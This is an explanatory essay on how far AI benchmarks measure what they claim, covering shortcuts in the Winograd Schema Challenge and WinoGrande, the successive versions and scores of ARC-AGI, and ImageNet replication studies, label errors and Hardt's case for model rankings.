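Trichelair and colleagues had already looked for shortcuts in the 273 sentences. They found 37 they called *associative*, because one noun goes better with the special word. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than trees.

They also found 131 *switchable* sentences, in which the two nouns can be swapped. In "Emma didn't pass the ball to Janie although she saw that she was open", swapping the names also swaps the right answer. A program that uses the situation described should change its choice, while one that merely favours one name will keep choosing it. The table combines their results with those of Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

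| Model | All 273 | Associative | Not associative | Switchable, as written | Switchable, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language models | 63.7% | 83.8% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-2 (774 million parameters) | 69.2% | 91.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 72.5% | 75.7% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 71.0% |

The 14 language models did well where word associations pointed to the answer, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when the names were swapped. Fine-tuned BERT lost little accuracy in either comparison, but it changed its answer after a swap only 55% of the time, when it should always have done so. Together with the two accuracy figures, this implies that it got both versions right for only about half of the switchable sentences.

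Association explains even less of the performance of models that scored around 90%. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa in the same way as Sakaguchi and colleagues. The model scored 89.7% on the full collection and 89.5% without the associative sentences, so the test's best-known flaw contributed almost nothing to the final score.

Elazar and colleagues then gave credit only when the model got both twins right, and the score fell to 79.4%, against 25% for guessing. Some fall was expected, because the model now had two chances to fail instead of one. But the two scores are consistent only if the model never got both twins of a pair wrong. All of its errors came from choosing the same noun both times, which it did in about a fifth of the pairs, as though the special word had made no difference. In the other four-fifths, it switched to the correct noun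 when the special word changed.

Their other test removed information that a person would need. They deleted both nouns from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", or kept only the last clause, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. It scored 60.7% on the first kind of fragment and 64.9% on the second. To get 64.9%, a model would need to find a usable clue in about 30% of the fragments and guess the rest. The special word therefore gave clues to the answer that the designers had not noticed, but these clues leave much of the 89.7% unexplained.

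Elazar and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to fine-tuning. They argue that there are far too many everyday facts for a model to learn from a set of practice questions, so fine-tuning should teach only the format of the task. If it raises the score a great deal, the model has probably learned something about the questions instead. Another possibility is that the model already had the knowledge and needed practice in applying it to pronouns. To test this, they took models that had not been fine-tuned, replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, and asked each model to fill in the special word, as in "because the trophy is too ...". With credit only for complete pairs, every model performed at chance. This is evidence against the second explanation, though models without fine-tuning may also have struggled with the format.

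GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, scored 88.3% on the challenge without any fine-tuning, after seeing at most a few dozen examples in its prompt. Its training text included some of the test questions, which may have raised its score. But Kocijan, Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the argument against the fine-tuned models does not apply to GPT-3.

### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues built a new set of problems, WinoGrande, because they suspected that the original Winograd problems overstated what machines could do. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in pairs, and other workers checked that each had a clear answer that word association did not give away. An algorithm then removed problems whose answers could be guessed from subtler patterns.

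The filter worked on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents text. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems and used it to turn the other 47,000 into embeddings. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random portions of these, removed up to 500 problems that at least three-quarters of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process until few such problems remained. A classifier this simple cannot reason about a situation, so any problem it gets right must contain a pattern that gives away the answer. In one rejected pair, both sentences say that William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, but one gives the reason as "he" being very weak and the other as "he" being very strong. A classifier can solve the pair by matching the negative word, "weak", to the negative description, which is William's.

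About 12,000 problems remained. People scored 94.0% on them, while RoBERTa scored 79.1% when trained on all the available examples and 59.4% when trained on 2% of them. The same method had nearly matched people on the original test.

The filter caused some of that gap, because it used RoBERTa's embeddings and so removed problems that were easy for RoBERTa. A low RoBERTa score on the remaining problems is therefore weaker evidence than a low score on problems chosen without reference to any model.

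Kocijan, Davis and colleagues also found that many of the surviving problems were poor. More than half no longer had their twin sentence. In one problem, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because one of the two is square, which the sentence has already stated. In another, duellists choose a knife over a gun because it could "partially injure them". By 2021 a newer model, fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other common-sense tests, still scored 91.3% on WinoGrande. Training on WinoGrande's problems had also produced the 90.1% score on the original Winograd Schema Challenge, the test WinoGrande was meant to improve on.

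### Warnings and a verdict

On 5 February 2011, when no system could do much better than guess, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis about the planned challenge. He expected it to produce ingenious brute-force methods that solved the puzzle without solving the problem of understanding. He thought the sentences were good examples but only one kind among thousands, and wrote that "very smart engineering types are going to be motivated to seek clever tricks".

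Others had similar doubts. That April, the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a system that passed would convince them it was intelligent. Charles Ortiz, who later helped organise the contest, was among those who suggested in 2013 that systems should also have to explain their answers. Much as Hovy had predicted, Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he led the work that reached 72.5%.

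Warnings like these are more convincing than complaints made afterwards. Once a machine has passed a test, a critic can look at how it did so and choose an objection to fit, which is why sceptics of AI are so often accused of moving the goalposts. Hofstadter made his prediction before there were any results, and it could have failed, for instance if the first program to master the schemas had also shown that it could reason about containers in a story or a packing plan.

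The warnings are imperfect evidence because they are on record through the designers' later recollections, and people are less likely to recall warnings that came to nothing. Hofstadter was also only partly right about how the challenge would be solved. Training on enormous quantities of text is arguably brute force, but he expected engineers to devise tricks for one narrow puzzle. Researchers instead took general-purpose language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and adapted them to the puzzle with some extra training.

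In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, the designers accept that the critics were right. They had wanted a test that was easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate measure of common sense, and they conclude that it met only the first two aims. They think their main mistake was to assume that a machine would have to use everyday knowledge to interpret pronouns, as people do. They also admit that the schemas covered common sense unevenly. For example, only one dealt with what people believe about other people's beliefs, and hardly any dealt with crafts or farming.

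The challenge's designers decided against asking for explanations because they saw no clear way to mark them. Other researchers later wrote correct and incorrect explanations for the schemas and asked models to tell them apart. As of 2022, models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation. This is some of the best evidence against treating the score as a measure of common sense, because the explanation task tests the same knowledge on the same sentences without relying on the choice of a noun.

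Under the distinction drawn earlier, the challenge was mainly a wrong measure, at least of common sense in general, because the shortcuts were in the sentences from the start and high scores carried over to unpublished schemas. It was a reasonably good test of whether a program can resolve difficult pronouns, and the systems that passed it were better at that than their predecessors.

The designers also wrote in 2022 that common sense remained one of the major problems facing AI. That is less true now, because today's language models are far better at everyday reasoning than those of 2019. The history of the challenge is about what a score of 90% showed about a model, and it doesn't set a limit on what machines can learn. RoBERTa, fine-tuned to choose between two nouns, reached that score but could not have explained how to pack the trophy. A current model can explain it, but could score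 at most ten points higher than RoBERTa on the same 273 sentences.

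## ARC-AGI: a reasoning test revised as scores rose

In November 2019, the Google researcher François Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can raise a system's skill at a task as far as they like by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. A high score may then reflect mostly what they supplied. This argument applies directly to results like that of Sakaguchi and colleagues, who nearly matched human performance on the Winograd sentences that same month by training a model on similar problems.

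Chollet gives the example of chess. A person who plays well must have learned to, using a general ability that would have served for many other things, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. Chollet concluded that skill at a fixed task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His formal version assesses a system over a range of tasks, rating it higher the further it generalises and lower the more prior knowledge and experience it needs to do so.

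### Puzzles that nobody can practise for

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of small visual puzzles. He first called it ARC and later ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, choosing the output grid's height and width and the colour of every cell. In one puzzle a red shape moves until it touches a blue one, and in another a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. The solver gets a few attempts, and an answer is correct only if every cell is right.

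Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help, and three examples are too few for ordinary machine learning. The puzzles require only what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as simple geometry, counting to about ten and the idea that objects persist, and no language or facts about the world. Chollet mostly avoided generating puzzles with a program, because a developer could reverse-engineer the program. He also kept some puzzles secret for competitions.

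Chollet suggested that a program able to solve ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this highly speculative and compared it with Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress at chess would lead to progress in thinking generally. He also acknowledged that nobody had checked whether ARC scores predicted performance on anything else, and that overlap between puzzles might allow shortcuts. He planned public competitions partly to find any shortcuts, which he said "should arise quickly in a competition setting".

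### How scores rose on the first version

The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, tried combinations of hand-written grid operations and kept those that reproduced the demonstration pairs. Such a search soon becomes unmanageable, because 100 operations can form a million three-step programs and a trillion six-step ones. Even so, the program solved 20% of the secret puzzles, while no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that 49% of the secret puzzles were solved by at least one team in 2020, always with some form of brute-force search. No single program scored that high, because it would also have needed to know which team's answer to submit for each puzzle. But since brute-force search could solve them, up to half of ARC's puzzles were the wrong measure of reasoning from the start.

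Over the next few years, developers made language models more than ten thousand times larger, but the best ARC score rose only to about a third. It then rose to 55.5% in 2024, largely through *test-time training*. For each new puzzle, developers briefly retrain a language model on altered copies of that puzzle's demonstration pairs, then use the resulting temporary model to predict the answer. Without this step, no system that directly predicted the output grid scored above 11%.

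Test-time training is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure, because the model learns something from a few examples. However, entrants also trained their models on imitation puzzles. One public collection contained 400,000 of them, and a separate tool could generate endless new examples of the 400 public training puzzles. Chollet had tried to choose puzzles that would be hard to generate artificially, but he did not succeed.

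The secret puzzles were also becoming less useful as a test, because four competitions had used the same 100 and had given entrants roughly 10,000 scores on them. A team that adds one grid operation to its program and sees its score rise by a point learns something about a hidden puzzle.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, came next. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle. That passed the nominal human baseline for the first time, although a hundredfold increase in spending added only 12 points. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

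Ryan Greenblatt, a programmer, had scored 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle. The 2024 report by Chollet and colleagues estimated that the same method would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle. A score therefore means little unless the amount of compute used is also reported.

Still, despite ARC's faults, o3's score reflected a real change in what AI could do, not just expensive search. Making models larger without adding reasoning had barely raised scores, and reasoning models soon made large gains in mathematics and programming too.

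Other work casts doubt on whether the first version required reasoning. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu et al., 2025) treats the grids as images. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes that paper's system as combining a vision transformer, a network designed for images, with a list of numbers intended to encode each puzzle's rule. The blogger shash42 cites Hu and colleagues' paper in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* as showing that ARC-AGI-1 "didn't really need reasoning".

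*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on the first version of the test, and another, CompressARC, that scored 20% with only 76,000. Networks like these can't hold a conversation, so a moderate ARC score plainly does not require general intelligence. But CompressARC does learn efficiently by Chollet's definition, because it starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Its prior knowledge came from its designers, who built useful symmetries into the network. Whether spotting a pattern in a grid counts as seeing or as reasoning also depends partly on how those words are defined.

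### Version 2 and the price of an answer

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021 and released it in March 2025. It keeps the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules, or apply a rule in steps that each depend on the last, which makes brute-force search much harder. The designers tested candidate puzzles on 407 people. For the evaluation sets, they kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. They used separate hidden sets for interim and final scores to limit leakage.

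Systems that had done well on the first version scored almost nothing on the second:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search, 2020 winner | 17% | 1.6% |
| Test-time training, 2024 winner | 56% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | 53% | 3.0% |
| Network with 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |

Version 2 is not a clean held-out check, because its puzzles are also harder for people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for the first version and 300 for the second. Some of the drop in scores must come from added difficulty and some from the loss of shortcuts, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. Search also still solves some of the new puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports 13.33% on the public puzzles of version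 2 from a program with no neural network, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

Cost also became part of the result. The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation that organises the competitions, plots each system's score against its cost per task, since a system can score higher by spending more. In 2025, a company called Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on version 2 from 31% to 54% by adding software that made it refine its answers repeatedly, which raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. That year's competition winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

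But cost per task is a proxy too, and it omits the prior knowledge and experience that Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account. A developer who first trains a model on a million imitation puzzles may even lower the cost of each answer.

When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt never mentioned ARC or explained which number stood for which colour, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. In their 2025 competition report, Chollet and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the model's training. They could not tell whether Google had intended this, or how much it had raised the score. Knowing the colour code is not enough to solve a puzzle, but a developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning,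 millions of times over. A secret test set gives little protection against such training if its puzzles closely resemble the public ones.

### Version 3 and the newest scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player must discover the rules and the aim by acting. Chollet had suggested an interactive format in 2019 as a more direct measure of learning. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether any two could be solved by one program at most half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

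The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need. *ARC-AGI-3* also states in advance that, to beat the test, an AI system must match or exceed human action efficiency on games it is seeing for the first time, averaged over all the private games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score does not penalise internal reasoning or earlier training on similar games.

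When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading systems scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% in May, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra had reached 99.9% by September. At its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

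The 99.9% score depends on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. A second setup, the *provider adapter*, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that these two features tripled an earlier model's score. A low standard score may therefore mean that a model cannot learn the game, or only that it performs badly when it loses its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both figures and still uses the standard setup to compare models on equal terms.

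The table shows results for three leading models as of 20 November 2026. Most of the figures come from ARC Prize, and the standard-setup scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
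| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon does slightly better than Argon, with 94.2% on version 2 and 99.1% on version 3.

Cheaper systems have nearly caught up on version 2. The yearly competition allows no internet access and only modest hardware. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won its Grand Prize with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, built on an open model, that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It ran on four graphics chips for twelve hours, or about three minutes for each of the contest's 240 hidden puzzles. Heavy spending on each answer can therefore no longer explain high scores on version 2. On version 3 the best competition score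 was 72.56%, and the Grand Prize for that version remains unclaimed.

### Did the designers move the goalposts?

Each time AI systems began to do well on ARC-AGI, its designers released a harder version. Some observers see this as an example of the *AI effect*, the old habit of deciding that whatever AI has just achieved isn't intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described a "chorus of critics" who responded to every advance by saying "that's not thinking". The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People often credit John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, with the complaint that as soon as something works, nobody calls it AI any more.

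ARC's designers have left themselves open to this charge. The paper on version 3 describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target". In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under that rule, passing any particular test cannot be enough to show that AGI has arrived.

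Choosing tasks because AI fails them also exaggerates the gap. shash42 imagines a designer who tests a model, discards the 70% of questions it gets right and publishes the rest. The model scores 0% on the published questions, but if its errors were random, an equally good model would score 70%. Real errors are not that random, and ARC's designers also require that people can solve the tasks. Still, their stated design rule is "easy for humans, hard for AI", so low scores at launch are partly due to how the tasks were selected.

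Chollet had answered the charge in 2019 by distinguishing a skill from the way a system acquired it. Chess skill is evidence of general ability in people, who have to learn the game, but not in a program, whose skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. On this view, someone who stops believing that chess requires intelligence after seeing a chess program has corrected a mistaken belief about what chess requires.

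Others doubt that ARC scores can support such broad conclusions. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that o3's result was not AGI and that ARC puzzles have a very specific structure, each with a single correct solution. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. This objection also applies to low scores. The 2024 competition report took years of poor ARC results as a sign that progress towards AGI had stalled, but if ARC measures only skill at grid puzzles, those results showed only that AI systems lacked that skill.

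The AI effect is a claim about why critics object, so we cannot use it to judge whether a particular objection is right. Three kinds of evidence can help.

One consideration is whether the critic objected before the machine passed, as Hofstadter did with the Winograd schemas. Chollet warned of shortcuts in 2019, and work on version 2 began three years before o3's result, so neither was an excuse invented after the result. Advance predictions can also count against the people who make them. Before releasing version 3, its designers expected AI to need far more actions than people, even when it solved a game. Astra needed fewer, and ARC Prize reported that the prediction had failed.

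Another question is whether the system fails on close variants of the task. Beger and colleagues tested five models from early 2026 on the public training puzzles of version 1. Each model had to draw the output grid, and also write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from false ones, invent an example, repair a broken one and work backwards from an output to an input. The three proprietary models drew the right grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles. The five models passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 newly written ones.

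Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tasks 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. Part of it is ordinary unreliability. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had previously passed everything, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tasks once each, and in 20.2% when given a single typical task five times. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and the study has no human scores on the five tasks. The remaining evidence is that models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then misapplied the rule elsewhere. That supports the objection for models of early 2026, but newer models may do much better.

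The last question is whether the critic has said what result would count as success. For version 3, the designers did, and ARC Prize accepts that Astra achieved it. ARC Prize had also said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI, so declining to call Astra AGI was consistent. But the only criterion for AGI is Chollet's rule about running out of tasks, which has no deadline.

The rule would be easier to test if ARC Prize tracked how long each version lasts. AI systems took five years to reach 85% on the first version. A model had passed 85% on the second by June 2026, about 15 months after its release, and reaching that score on the third took about five months with the provider adapter. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Before any model attempts it, its designers could publish the score that would count as success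 and the claim about AI they would accept if a model reached that score.

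## ImageNet: a test that kept ranking models correctly

ImageNet, the best-known test in computer vision, stayed partly reliable after years of competition, unlike the Winograd schemas and the first versions of ARC-AGI. Researchers tuned models to the same public images for most of a decade. When others tried those models on new images, the scores fell sharply, but the order of the models barely changed.

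### A decade on one test set

In the ImageNet task, a model assigns a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, from computer mice to Saharan horned vipers. ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of each class and paid crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to confirm that each picture showed the right object. Models learn from a training set, and researchers usually test them on a separate set of 50,000 images. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images for which a model's first choice matches the label, while *top-5 accuracy* accepts any of its five best guesses. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points and helped to start the deep-learning boom. The lowest error rate in the yearly contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025).

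As with ARC's secret puzzles, each use of a test set leaks a little information about it, so statisticians advise locking it away. If researchers keep whichever version of a network scores best on the test images, and others then build on it, each choice may favour a version that merely happens to suit those images. *Adaptive overfitting* occurs when these choices raise accuracy on the test set above accuracy on new images from the same source.

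One round of this does little harm. At 75% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 50,000 images is about 0.2 points, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good networks would score only about 0.6 points too high. But researchers repeated such rounds on ImageNet for years, and the leading networks were often less than half a point apart.

### New images, same order

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. At least ten workers saw each image. The researchers then picked 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often as the original ones, and removed any that were wrong. They also collected 2,000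 new images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Researchers had probably tuned to CIFAR-10 even more heavily than to ImageNet, because running it takes little compute.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. The table shows top-1 accuracy for some of the ImageNet models.

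| Model | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Recht and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the original images lost less accuracy on the new ones. Each extra point on the original images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If reuse of the test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came from the longest series of choices based on that test set. In the extreme case, accuracy on new images would have stopped improving while the official score kept rising.

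### Why the scores fell

With 10,000 images, chance moves a score by only about one point, so it cannot explain the fall. Recht and colleagues' leading explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. They tested this by drawing three sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. In the set matched to the original, workers had picked each image 73% of the time on average, and models scored 11.8 points below their original accuracy. On a set with an average of 85%, they scored 3.2 points below. On the images that workers had picked most often, 93% of the time, they scored 2.1 points above it. A detail of how the researchers chose correctly labelled photographs therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the range of scores among all the convolutional networks invented since AlexNet.

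Harder images also explain why the best networks lost least. In an illustrative model from Recht and colleagues, each network has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer follows a cumulative normal curve in the difference between the two. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, that difference shrinks equally for every network. With a shift of 0.45 standard deviations for CIFAR-10, a network at 98.4% should fall to 95.5%, and one at 85.6% to 73.0%. The measured scores were 95.5% and 73.1%. The weaker network lost about four times as many points because it started on a steeper part of the curve. The slopes above 1 therefore don't show that newer networks cope better with unfamiliar images.

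The explanation for the drop isn't settled, though none of the other possible causes would change the order of the models much. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting might have lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount, which their experiment couldn't detect. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) cites a later study that traced the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication selected its images. Wrong labels may also account for part of it, since at least 436 of the 10,000 new images are mislabelled, according to a 2026 estimate.

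Heavy reuse of the test set may have done so little damage because researchers used it only to choose between networks that had already learned from the training images. This applies much weaker optimisation pressure than training directly on the test score, the way reinforcement learning trains on a reward model's score. The networks were similar too, and on CIFAR-10 they made many of the same errors, so one was less likely to beat another by luck. Recht and colleagues also suggest that a community that mostly reacts to clear improvements learns little about individual test images, but they had little evidence for preferring one explanation over another.

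Rankings also held up on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a follow-up study which found that Kaggle's public leaderboards predicted the ranking on hidden data very well, even with thousands of teams competing.

### Errors that the replication copied

Recht and colleagues repeated the original labelling procedure, including its faults, so their new images could not show whether the labels were a good target. To test that, Beyer and colleagues had several models propose labels for the 50,000 original images, and asked five people to judge each proposal wherever a model disagreed with the official label. An answer then counted as right if it named anything that people agreed was in the picture.

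Each point gained on the old labels brought 0.86 points on the new ones for the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 for the stronger half. Some of the later progress had come from learning the labellers' habits. For example, most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. Some of that agreement could be legitimate, if the official label names the most prominent object, but often the label just reflects the search term that found the picture.

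Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since relabelled all 50,000 images, using trained annotators with help from AI models. They judge about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class.

Their results also suggest how closely some models have learned the original labels. The annotators reject the original label on 4,150 images, not counting those with no valid class. EVA-02, a supervised model (one that learns from ImageNet's own labels), scores 91.3% against the original labels. Given its accuracy on the other images, it must have given the rejected label on at least a third of the 4,150 to reach that score. With 1,000 classes to choose from, this is very unlikely to be luck. EVA-02 may have learned the labellers' mistakes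 from the training set, or it may confuse the same lookalike species that they did. The new annotators are not wildlife experts either, so some of the rejected labels may be right.

Correcting the labels changes how models trained in different ways rank against each other. DINOv3, from the supervised group, drops from fifth to seventh of ten, while SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text, rises from sixth to fourth. The order within each of the three families that Volkov and colleagues tested stays the same. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gains 5.1 points and EVA-02 gains 0.05, which cuts EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 from 18.8 points to 13.7.

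### Beyond pictures from the web

Few people care about ImageNet photographs for their own sake, so it matters that the ranking of models also holds on other tasks with web images. In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on a range of other image benchmarks. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) used noisy material from the web to build a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

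Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, pointed out that all 12 datasets in the 2019 study came from the web. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and trained each further on six datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes. The table covers only the networks above 70% on ImageNet and shows every task's score on a scale from 0 to 100.

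| Task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in human cells | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photos | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Classifying satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

A developer who switched to a much better ImageNet network would therefore have gained half a point or less on four of the six tasks. The networks still had room to improve on diabetic eye disease, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the flat results there. The winning entry in a Kaggle contest on that dataset scored 0.936, where 1 means perfect agreement with clinicians. With extra data and image augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures), Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while the deeper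 ResNet-152 reached 0.890. Augmentation of colour and shape alone raised the score by about 0.03, more than any newer design did.

Among good networks, ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of which will perform best on retinal scans, and this ranking failure limits what anyone can claim for ImageNet. The trend across all 19 networks still looks strong because early ones such as AlexNet do poorly on everything.

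### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist who co-wrote *ImageNot*, bases a general account of benchmarks on these results in his book on the science of benchmarks. He summarises the account in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Hardt accepts most of the standard complaints, including that researchers overfit to benchmarks and that Goodhart's law warns against competing on a statistic. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers ignored the statistical rules for using test sets and the field advanced anyway. He explains this by arguing that model rankings carry over between datasets to a surprising degree, although accuracy figures don't, even between similar ones. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of a benchmark.

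Label errors can make scores badly wrong without changing the order of the models. If 12% of labels are wrong and no model can predict the mistakes, a model that classifies 90% of images correctly scores about 79%, and one that classifies 80% correctly scores about 70%. Hardt's group reports in the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when annotators are unreliable, it is best for benchmarking to collect a single noisy label per image, because the money is better spent on more images. But the argument holds only if the errors hurt every model about equally, and EVA-02 seems to have been able to predict some of them.

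Hardt thinks a second condition no longer holds for language models. ImageNet-era networks mostly learned from the same training set, so a difference in score reflected a difference in design. Language models learn from huge collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect, and a worse model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. The extreme case is contamination, where the training data includes the test questions themselves, and researchers have since found this with coding tests. Training on similar questions also raises scores, as it did with the Winograd schemas. Hardt compares the models to two students who have prepared unequally for an exam.

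His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures a slightly different property. It shows which model would be best to build on, while someone who plans to use a model as it comes may still prefer the one that had already trained for the task.

Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem. Hardt notes that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order at the top, even though the top models themselves have not changed. The introduction to an October 2026 interview with him, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, summarises his overall view that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

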